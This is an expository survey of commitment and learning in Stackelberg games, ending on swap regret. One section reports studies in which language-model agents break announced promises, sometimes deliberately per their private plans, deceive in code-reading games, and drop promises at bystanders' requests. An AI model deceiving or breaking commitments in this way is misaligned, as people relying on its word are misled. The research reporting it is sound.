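Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that a reputation built on noisy evidence is temporary. Their example has the same seller payoffs and customer best responses as the quality game. Suppose customers see only reviews, which are positive 90 per cent of the time after good service and 10 per cent of the time after bad. If customers knew that the seller was ordinary, even a very patient seller could average a payoff of at most 1.875. If they instead give a small probability to the seller being the commitment type, a very patient ordinary seller averages nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

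But that average is calculated at the start of the game, and the reputation doesn't last. If customers were sure that even an ordinary seller would provide good service today, they would dismiss a negative review as bad luck, much like the follower in Bagwell's example. Bad service then wouldn't hurt the seller's reputation, so the seller would provide it. An ordinary seller must therefore provide bad service at least sometimes, which makes every review informative about its type. Given enough reviews, customers will almost certainly work out that the seller is ordinary. This reasoning applies most directly when behaviour depends only on the seller's current reputation, but Cripps and colleagues prove the result for all Nash equilibria.

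If a seller has a reputation for always providing good service and customers observe its service perfectly, one bad service reveals that it is an ordinary seller. The threat of exposure can keep an ordinary seller providing good service forever. But a reputation for providing good service 51 per cent of the time wears away even with perfect observation, because one bad service doesn't reveal that the seller is ordinary.

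A patient seller loses little when its reputation eventually fails, because the failure comes so late that the lost profit has little present value at the start. The failure matters more to customers who arrive late. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation needs some process that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the seller's type, such as the possibility that the type changes over time.

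### Appointing someone with different aims

A leader that would be tempted to break a promise can delegate the decision to someone who would have no reason to break it. Suppose the owner of the first firm in the quantity duopoly appoints a manager who maximises profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit sold. The manager's best response to the rival's output q₂ is (15 − q₂)/2, compared with (12 − q₂)/2 for the owner. When the manager and the rival choose simultaneously, they produce 6 and 3, the same quantities as a Stackelberg leader and follower. The owner earns 18 if it can deduct the expected bonus from the manager's salary.

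The rival has to know about the bonus and believe that the owner can't secretly cancel it. Otherwise it has no reason to produce less than 4.

If both owners appoint managers, each does best to offer a bonus of 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.5, less than the 16 it would earn if neither owner had appointed a manager. A user who has their learning agent pay fines for certain actions, as in the payment games of Kolumbus and colleagues, is also delegating to an agent whose incentives differ from their own.

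### Programs that read each other

A program can be a more transparent delegate than a manager. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other programs' source code and then chooses that player's action. The programs form an equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

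Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Both players submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player that submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching programs. The players meet only once and need no history. More generally, programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. Readable programs don't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

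Comparing texts is fragile, since an extra space is enough to make two cooperative programs defect. A program called FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate even if their texts differ. If a proof of their cooperation exists, each finds it and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement, so this proof exists.

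In the quality game, the seller could publish a program that provides good service with probability 0.51. Customers who read it would know the odds before buying, without testing hundreds of purchases, and the seller would earn 2.49. Customers would still need to know that the published program determines the service they get and that the seller can't influence its random numbers. An independent body could run the program, for example.

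Predicting how two programs will interact can be hard even when both are short. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves how every pair in a library of eight programs plays. The proofs are machine-checked, and some were written by hand and others by a language-model agent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead has language models interpret the code approximately, which is more practical than a proof but could be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played by writing programs. Cooperative strategies emerged, but so did deceptive ones, even though the players could read each other's code.

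### Why published weights give less assurance

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine its behaviour as completely as a program's text does, since anyone with the weights, the input and the random draws can reproduce the output. But a reader can check both branches of the conditional cooperator above, while no known method can establish what a large network will do on every input from its billions of weights.

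The follower therefore has to test the network. If it finds no breach in 3,000 independent tests, it can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below 0.1 per cent, but only for inputs like the ones it tested. The owner may know of a rare input that makes the network behave differently. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, none of which are in the weights.

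One use of readable programs also works for learning agents. A short program can compare two agents' weight files and cooperate only if they match, even if no one understands the weights. Two agents with the same weights may still behave differently if their instructions differ, so the program would have to compare those too.

A policy is revocable if it can be retrained. Suppose the first firm in the duopoly publishes a network that always produces 6. Once the rival has settled on 3, the firm can retrain the network to produce 4.5. Even if the rival understood the original weights perfectly, it would know only how the network behaved before retraining.

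An owner can replace either a short program or a network's weights, but customers can reread the program before every purchase. They can easily detect a change in the weights, but they have to test the network again to learn whether the change matters. Published weights therefore commit the owner only while something prevents their replacement, such as the cost of retraining or a third party that controls the running system. Slow retraining may be enough to commit the owner if the follower adapts much faster, as in Zrnic and colleagues' model of the mail filter.

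### Four mechanisms tested on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several of these substitutes on the same agents. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a small Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points.

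Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
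- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, and its plan is public. It is in effect a readable program run by a third party.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it, which avoids the problem Jackson and Wilkie identified with unilateral side payments.

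The results below are payoffs, not cooperation rates. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Average with all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
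| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation with the fuller records, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The mechanisms that rely on future rounds also need a high enough chance that play continues. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the theory doesn't predict the large differences in the table.

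Contracts may have done best because they made the final decision simple. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation a weakly dominant action, one that was never worse than defecting and sometimes better. A model then didn't have to predict what the others would do. Mediation did less well at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to the mediator. After selection had made weaker models rare, the two mechanisms did equally well.

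The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, a failure of reputation that the theory of patient sellers rules out. More information about past partners also made the results worse. However, the setting differs from Levine and Fudenberg's because every player has future rounds to play and the players don't know that any of them might be committed to cooperating.

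Average payoffs with contracts were high but unequal across models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. They ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than the result of any single match-up.

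### Contracts that agents write themselves

In CoopEval, a contract only has to assign payments to a few possible actions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave language models a longer task where the models had to agree on who would help whom and when. Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest are red for one player and blue for the other. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip.

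Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. A player whose partner has already paid for its moves may gain by keeping its own chips, so these promises are easy to break. Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract that the players could negotiate beforehand:

- In a **coded trading contract**, a judge model turns the negotiated terms into a structured list of squares and payers. Each transfer happens automatically when a player reaches a listed square, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
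- In a **plain-language trading contract**, the negotiation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- In a **coded points contract**, players agree to transfer some of their points if one of them reaches the goal.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. A coded trading contract raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with the coded contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a plain-language contract.

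Plain-language trading contracts did worse than coded ones even though both covered about 2.6 squares per game. The two players together needed help with four squares, so they still had to trade for the rest, but they made only 1.4 further offers per game under plain-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under coded ones. When models declined an offer, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time with plain language and 74 per cent with code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that plain-language contracts made models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. The precise list in a coded contract may have made the missing squares easier to notice.

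The form of the contract also affected how the players shared the gains. On boards where only one player needed help, coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and had no significant effect on the stronger player's. About half of these contracts assigned the same number of squares to each player. Points contracts were much less equal, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player was due to receive points from the other.

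Both experiments assume that agreements are enforced. CoopEval builds contract payments into the payoffs, and in Wyse and colleagues' game the software moves the chips or points. Wyse and colleagues report that their judge was highly accurate, but the agents didn't have to pay it, collect evidence for it or persuade it to act. The results show how well models use enforceable agreements, but not who would enforce them in practice.

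### Promises that nothing enforces

In the same board game without enforcement, players failed to honour an average of 32 per cent of their promises to pay for each other's moves. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Some failures were not deliberate, because the player had run out of the right chips.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of one-shot games. The experimenters assigned the promises by telling each model what it had announced, and they tested every possible combination of announcements. A model that ignored its announcement and always chose the selfish action would keep some promises by accident and break the rest, so the overall rate is hard to distinguish from what indifference to promises would produce. Most of the models'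 written reasoning also showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

On average, models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models choose their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes, but it did 62 per cent of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate ranged from 10 to 99 per cent across games. In the games with the most broken announcements,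 the models had usually written in their private plans that they would break them, although such plans may not reflect how a model reaches its decision.

A model can break its announcement without taking advantage of the others. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama models announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each earned 3, one more than if all had ordered the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 models announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each.

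Mixed groups had more trouble. Llama tended to act as though the others' announcements were binding, and GPT-5.2 and Claude did not. A single Llama model playing with four Claude models earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude model earned 2.62, and ten rounds didn't close the gap. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Repetition made their announcements reliable but didn't make them cooperate, and by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it.

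An agent can also fail to keep a promise that it has no reason to break. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies language-model agents that promise to do things their deployment doesn't allow. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions can't keep a promise to follow up next week. A penalty for breaking the promise would help only if it stopped the agent from making the promise.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether agents know who can cancel a promise. In simulated workplace chats, smaller models kept a promise even after its recipient released them from it. Larger models and those that reasoned step by step dropped promises when anyone told them to. Almost all the models resumed a cancelled promise at a bystander's request. Under Schelling's definition, the recipient of a promise can release the agent from it, and a promise that any bystander can cancel commits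 the agent to very little. Agents did better when they had an explicit rule about who could release them and kept a record of each promise's current status.

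## Leaders who must learn how the follower responds

The seller in the quality game can earn 2.5 by providing good service half the time, because that is just often enough for the customer to buy. This threshold depends on the customer's payoffs, which a real seller may not know. The seller can still find the threshold by committing to different rates of good service and watching whether the customer buys. Computer scientists call each trial a query.

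### Finding a single threshold

Suppose the seller knows only that the customer buys if good service is certain and stays away if bad service is certain. The seller first tries providing good service at a rate of 0.5, and the customer buys. The threshold for buying must then lie between 0 and 0.5, so the seller tries 0.25. The customer stays away, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. This procedure, called binary search, halves the range with every query. After ten queries the range is less than 0.001 wide, and the seller can commit to the top of it.

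If the customer's payoffs are round numbers, the seller can find the threshold exactly. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 10 are at least 1/90 apart. Seven queries narrow the range to a width of 1/128, so it can contain only one such fraction, which here is one half. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of bits in the payoffs.

Precision costs the seller about 2 in earnings in any round where the customer refuses. Once the range is down to 0.002, another query can raise later earnings by only 0.001 a round, so it isn't worth making unless about 2,000 rounds remain.

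### Mapping all the follower's replies

A leader with three actions, such as good, average and bad service, has a triangle of mixtures to search. Each of the follower's replies is best in one region of that triangle. The regions are convex, meaning that a reply that is best against two commitments is also best against every mixture of the two, because the follower's expected payoff from a reply is an average over the leader's actions. At the borders between regions, two replies earn the follower the same amount, so the borders are straight lines, or flat surfaces when the leader has more actions.

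Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, gave the first general method for finding these regions:

1. The leader queries random commitments until it has seen every reply whose region is reasonably large.
2. It starts with the whole triangle as the provisional region of each reply.
3. It queries a commitment that lies in two provisional regions, then uses binary search along the line from there to a known commitment with a different reply. This leads it to a point on an undiscovered border.
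4. It queries several commitments very close to that point and searches between pairs with different replies. This gives it enough points to work out the whole border.
5. It trims the provisional regions along the border and repeats the last two steps until no regions overlap.
6. It solves the linear program for each region, as it would if it had known the follower's payoffs, and picks the best solution.

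The table compares this method with two later ones. The leader has m actions and the follower has n, each payoff takes L bits, and V is the share of all commitments that the smallest region covers. The query counts are approximate and omit constant factors.

| Method | Queries | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Letchford and colleagues | $\frac{n \log n}{V} + mn^2L$ | No two borders coincide |
| Peng and colleagues | $mn^2L + n\binom{m+n}{m}$ | No coinciding borders or unusual crossings, and ties broken as the leader needs |
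| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | $n^2\left(m^7 L \log\frac{1}{\zeta} + \binom{m+n}{m}\right)$ | None of these, but the method may fail with probability ζ |

The weakness of the first method is the term with V. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* that 1/V can grow like $2^{mL}$, which is already about a million with two leader actions ($m = 2$) and 10-bit payoffs ($L = 10$).

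### Why small regions are hard to find

Suppose the customer can also buy an annual subscription, which it prefers only if the probability of good service is at least 0.999. A seller that queries at random will see this reply about once in a thousand attempts, so it could easily miss it, even if a subscription would earn far more than ordinary sales.

Peng and colleagues find such replies by checking the corners of each provisional region. Once the seller knows the customer starts buying at 0.5, the provisional region for buying runs from 0.5 to 1. If the customer bought at both ends, it would also buy everywhere in between, because the region where it buys is convex. At 1 it subscribes instead, so the seller finds the missing reply with a single query.

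This works well if either player has few actions. The term $\binom{m+n}{m}$, which bounds the number of corners of each region, is 66 when the leader has two actions and the follower has ten, but 184,756 when both have ten.

Peng and colleagues also prove that in some games every method needs exponentially many queries. In their example, the leader knows all the follower's payoffs except those from one special reply. That reply is best only in a tiny region near one of many corners, and the follower's behaviour elsewhere doesn't reveal which one. With 20 leader actions, there are 184,756 possible corners. If the special reply is valuable enough to the leader, the leader can't get close to its best payoff without finding that region.

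The leader may not always want to find such a region. Letchford and colleagues argue that solutions in very small regions are too unstable to rely on. For example, a seller that depended on subscriptions would lose them if its rate of good service slipped from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

In *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) correct two problems with the method of Peng and colleagues. One is that the follower is often indifferent between replies at a corner, and the method assumes it will give whichever one the algorithm needs. They instead query a point just inside the region and prove that, if this point is close enough to the corner, the follower's reply there is also a best response at the corner.

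The other problem is that the earlier method picks random commitments without limiting how many digits they have. Such a commitment can lie so close to a border that binary search needs exponentially many steps to separate the two. Bacchiocchi and colleagues choose their random commitments from a grid. A finer grid makes the searches longer but reduces the chance that the method fails.

### Followers of several unknown types

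The seller may also face customers with different thresholds. Suppose a share λ of customers buy only if the probability of good service is at least 0.8, while the rest buy if it is at least 0.5. The seller earns 2.5 − 2λ on average with a probability of 0.5 and 2.2 with a probability of 0.8, so the higher probability is better if more than 15 per cent of customers have the higher threshold.

How the seller learns λ depends on what it can observe. At a rate of 0.5, it can learn λ by counting refusals. At 0.8 everyone buys, so it can't learn λ from sales alone, but it still could if it found out each customer's type afterwards. Researchers call observing whether customers buy "action feedback" and observing their types "type feedback".

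Stackelberg regret is how much less the leader earns in total while learning than it would have earned by using its best commitment from the start. Unlike ordinary regret, it accounts for how the follower would have responded to a different commitment. A leader that estimates how common each follower type is typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. Over $T$ rounds these errors add up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

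*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin et al., 2025) assumes that the leader knows the payoffs of every follower type but not how common each type is. With one follower of K possible types, regret is at most about $\sqrt{\min\{m,K\}\,T}$ under type feedback and $K\sqrt{T}$ under action feedback, ignoring logarithmic factors. With several followers whose payoffs don't depend on each other's actions, regret under type feedback is at most about $\sqrt{mT}$, however many followers there are.

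Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, drop the assumption that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. They argue that this assumption is unrealistic in security, where a defender would have to know which targets every possible attacker prefers. Without the assumption, the kind of feedback the leader receives matters much more.

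| | Type feedback | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of each type known | Regret grows like √T | Regret grows like √T, but with a larger multiplier |
| Payoffs of each type unknown | Regret grows like √T | Regret can be exponential in the number of bits |

Bollini and colleagues prove that, under action feedback, any algorithm can lose a constant share of the attainable payoff for about $2^{2L}$ rounds, even in a game with only a few actions and types. With 32-bit numbers, that is around $2^{64}$ rounds. In the games behind this result, the leader earns something only in a tiny region where all the types choose the same useful action, and the responses it sees elsewhere are always the same. Checking corners helps with a single follower but not here, because the same reply at two commitments may come from different types. The leader therefore can't conclude that any type would give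 that reply at the commitments in between.

With type feedback, the leader can map each type's regions separately. At each stage, Bollini and colleagues' algorithm estimates how common the types are, sets aside the rarest, maps the regions of the others and rules out commitments that clearly perform too poorly. The next stage halves the permitted error and includes rarer types. A shop whose customers have accounts might have type feedback, but a defender who never identifies the attackers would not.

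### A follower that misleads the leader

All these methods assume that the follower gives its best response to each commitment, without considering what the leader will learn from that response. A customer who expects to come back could do better by refusing to buy unless the probability of good service is at least 0.99. The seller's search then settles at a probability of about 0.99, where the seller earns 2.01 instead of 2.5 and the customer gets 1.98 instead of 1.

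Refusing during the search leaves the customer no worse off than honesty would, because staying away gives a payoff of 1, the same as an honest customer gets once the seller has found the true threshold. The seller also can't detect the deception from the replies, because a customer who values good service at only 1.01 would reply the same way.

The follower has in effect become a leader, because the seller is responding to the customer's rule for when to buy. The deception works only because the seller has to learn the customer's true payoffs, since a seller that already knew them could ignore the refusals.

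Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how far this kind of deception can go. They build on two 2019 papers by Jiarui Gan and co-authors. In one, the follower can imitate only a limited list of payoff tables, so it can find the best one by trying them all. The other allows any payoffs but considers only security games. Birmpas and colleagues allow any payoffs in any finite game and show that the follower can bring about commitment $x$ and reply $j$ exactly when

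$$u_L(x,j) \;\ge\; \max_{x'} \min_{k} u_L(x',k).$$

The right side is the leader's maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can't push the leader below this value, because the leader could always switch to the commitment that guarantees it. The follower could bring about any outcome that meets the condition by answering every other commitment with the reply that is worst for the leader. A leader might notice that no real payoffs would produce such behaviour, but Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find false payoffs that lead to the same outcome, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding the best ones.

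The seller's maximin value is 1, from bad service with no sale. The customer could therefore insist that good service be certain, which would give each of them 2. In another game, adapted from an example by Birmpas and colleagues, the leader loses almost everything:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

An honest follower plays Left as long as the leader plays Down at least 10 per cent of the time. The leader therefore plays Up 90 per cent of the time and earns 0.9, while the follower gets 0.1. If the follower behaves as if Right were worth 0.99 to it, the leader has to play Down 99 per cent of the time to keep it playing Left. The leader then earns 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

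Such a follower needs to know the leader's payoffs, but it may be able to learn these too. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies a follower that does not know them at first. The follower acts as if it had various payoffs of its own, observes which outcome the leader aims for in each case, and uses this to work out how best to mislead the leader.

### Misleading a leader that learns by trial and error

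A leader can fall for this even if it never tries to infer the follower's payoffs. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a leader that commits to single actions and uses a no-regret algorithm to learn which of them earns it the most. They give this example:

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
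| Second action | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best response to either action is the first reply. The leader then earns 0.3 from its first action and 0.2 from its second, so it learns to choose the first, which leaves the follower with 0.1. If the follower answers the first action with the second reply, it loses 0.05 each time, but the leader earns only 0.1 from that action and so learns to choose its second action, which gives the follower 1.

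Yu and Chen also design a follower that learns both players' payoffs from noisy observations while it manipulates the leader. They argue that a follower that sees only its own payoffs can do no better than best respond. This claim may be too strong, because the follower can still observe what the leader does. The follower in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* infers the leader's payoffs from such observations.

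### Making deception unprofitable

A follower that won't return has nothing to gain from misleading the leader. Letchford and colleagues therefore assume that the leader meets a new follower in every round, or one that doesn't look ahead. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues consider a follower that returns but values later payoffs less than earlier ones.

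Suppose the customer values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. It is offered good service with a probability of 0.75, so buying would pay 1.5 and refusing pays 1. Refusing makes sense only if it leads to better offers later. If the seller waits D rounds before acting on any reply, those better offers are further away. They can't add more than 1 a round, because the customer can always get 1 and never gets more than 2. The total value of misleading the seller is therefore at most

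$$\gamma^{D} + \gamma^{D+1} + \cdots \;=\; \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 47 rounds, this is about 0.07. The customer will then accept the offer of 0.75, because it would lose 0.5 by refusing. It might still give a misleading reply when its two choices differ by less than 0.07, which happens only at rates between about 0.465 and 0.535.

The seller can allow for this remaining error by using the kind of robust commitment introduced earlier. The rate at which the customer appears to switch can be wrong by about 0.035, so the seller adds this much to the rate it observes and still earns at least about 2.43. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) takes a similar approach to followers that respond to forecasts of the leader's strategy. The leader learns from replies that are only approximately best, then adjusts its commitment to allow for errors in the forecasts. The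 seller's small margin wouldn't protect it without the delay, because a patient customer could pretend its threshold is 0.99.

The seller can keep experimenting while it waits. It can try 47 different rates in the first 47 rounds and another 47 in the next 47 before acting on the first set of replies. Haghtalab and colleagues show that collecting replies in batches like this often leads to much smaller losses than running many separate copies of a learning algorithm side by side.

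They also develop a learning method for security games that tolerates misleading replies. In these games, the payoffs from attacking a target depend only on how well the defender covers it. When the attacker chooses a target, the defender can conclude that its own best plan covers that target at least about as well as its current plan does. A slightly misleading reply makes this conclusion only slightly wrong. The number of queries the method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, n, compared with n³ for the method of Peng and colleagues.

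The main weakness of delay is that it has to grow with the follower's patience. For the bound above to fall below 0.1, the seller has to wait 44 rounds if γ is 0.9, 688 if γ is 0.99 and more than 9,000 if γ is 0.999. The follower also has to believe that the seller won't act on its replies sooner, although the seller would like to use them immediately. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the leader commits to its whole learning procedure in advance, before it has learned which strategy to commit to, and they describe a third party that could hold back the replies.

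### When both players are patient

Delay works because the follower is less patient than the leader. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) instead studies two equally patient players who differ only in what they know. Chance selects a game from a distribution known to both. One player learns which game it is, and the other gets at most an imperfect hint. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game and cares about its average payoff over a very large number of rounds. The game of choosing algorithms always has a Nash equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value. But there is a distribution of games for which the less informed player gets less than its average Stackelberg value in every pure equilibrium.

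The quality game shows how this can happen, although it falls outside the theorem because good service is a dominated action. Suppose half of all customers have a threshold of 0.5 and the other half have a threshold of 0.99. A seller that could tell them apart would earn an average of 2.255. If a seller that cannot tell them apart offers 0.5 to customers who accept that rate and 0.99 to those who hold out, patient customers of the first kind will also hold out, and the seller will earn 2.01 from each customer. If it never offers more than 0.5, it can earn 2.5 from the first kind but at most 1 from the second, by providing bad service, for an average of 1.75.

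The less informed player may still learn which game it is playing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that if it used this knowledge to get its full Stackelberg value, the informed player would have done better with an algorithm that hid the game. They argue that earlier work reached more hopeful conclusions because at least one player in it wasn't acting rationally over the long run. For example, a customer who will return thousands of times makes a mistake by buying at 0.5 if they know the seller is searching for their threshold.

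The theorem shows that learning can fail in this way, not that it usually does. The disadvantage may also disappear if neither player knows the game for certain. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find cases where the player with the poorer hint about the game gets its average Stackelberg value and the player with the better hint does not, because the less informed player can identify the game faster once play begins.

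## Followers that are learning algorithms

In the quality game, the seller's best commitment is to provide good service at random half the time. Suppose it instead provides good service for 500 rounds and bad service for the next 500, without announcing anything. The customer always picks the action that would have earned more in total so far, a rule called fictitious play. After 500 rounds, buying has earned the customer 1,000, and staying away would have earned 500. From then on, buying earns nothing and staying away would earn 1 a round, so the two totals become equal only after the last round. The customer therefore buys in every round, and the seller averages 2.5 a round, its Stackelberg value.

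The customer has no regret, because it would also have earned 1,000 by always staying away. It would have earned 1,500 by leaving when the service got worse, but regret compares its earnings only with those from a single action used throughout.

The schedule has the same effect as an announced mixture. The customer responds to the average of its past experience, and the seller keeps that average at or above one half until the end by providing the good service first. The seller has to know how the customer learns, because a customer who considered only the last 50 rounds would stop buying after about 25 bad ones.

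### What a leader can get from any no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The leader can do this by playing the same mixed strategy in every round, which is its Stackelberg strategy adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response.

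In the quality game, no schedule can earn the seller more than 2.5 on average in the long run. The customer earns 1 whenever it stays away, so its regret for not always staying away depends only on its purchases. That regret stays small only if about half or more of the purchases bring good service. The seller then averages at most 2.5 on purchases and earns at most 1 in the other rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg value is also the limit in every other game where the learner has only two actions, and in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

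### Exploiting a learner with three actions

With three actions, the leader gets much more against some no-regret learners. In this example from Deng and colleagues, the leader picks the row, and 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. But Right is a best response only if the leader plays Bottom at most half the time, and the leader's average payoff against Right is then at most 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

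Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The table shows the total payoff each of the learner's actions would have earned.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds, which gives the leader nothing, and then Right for 450 rounds, which gives the leader 2 per round. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but its total is so low after the first half that it catches up only at the end. The leader averages 0.9 a round, and approaches 1 if the small number shrinks as the game gets longer. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned it more.

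Fictitious play has no regret here, but it isn't a no-regret algorithm. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that an opponent who can predict a learner's next action can always make that action the wrong one, so a no-regret algorithm has to randomise. The leader can still exploit mean-based algorithms that randomise, such as multiplicative weights. An algorithm is mean-based if, in a game of T rounds, it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's past total payoff is more than γT behind the best one's, where γ goes to zero as T grows. These algorithms switch from Left to Right more gradually than fictitious play, but the leader's average still approaches 1.

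The earliest result of this kind was about sales. Hartline reports that Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 how a seller can extract the full value of its goods from a mean-based buyer whose valuations vary randomly. The seller would earn only the ordinary monopoly revenue from a fully rational buyer.

Finding the most profitable schedule is difficult in general. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the running total of each action's payoffs, so the leader must steer these totals through the regions where different actions have the highest total. Deng and colleagues conjecture that there is always an optimal path that either has few steps or repeats a cycle of few steps, but they give no method for finding it. Assos and colleagues later showed that the problem is NP-hard even if the leader knows the learner's payoffs.

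### Swap regret

The learner in the example could have noticed its mistake by looking only at the 450 rounds in which it played Right. The leader played Bottom in all of them, so Middle would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret measures losses of this kind. It is the most a player could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played it, with some other fixed action:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(\pi(x_t), y_t) - u(x_t, y_t) \,\big],$$

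where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for all actions. The learner's ordinary regret is 0 in the example, but its swap regret is 450.

An algorithm has no swap regret if its average swap regret per round goes to zero. Such an algorithm in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right starts afresh and soon shows that Middle is better. Blum and Mansour showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

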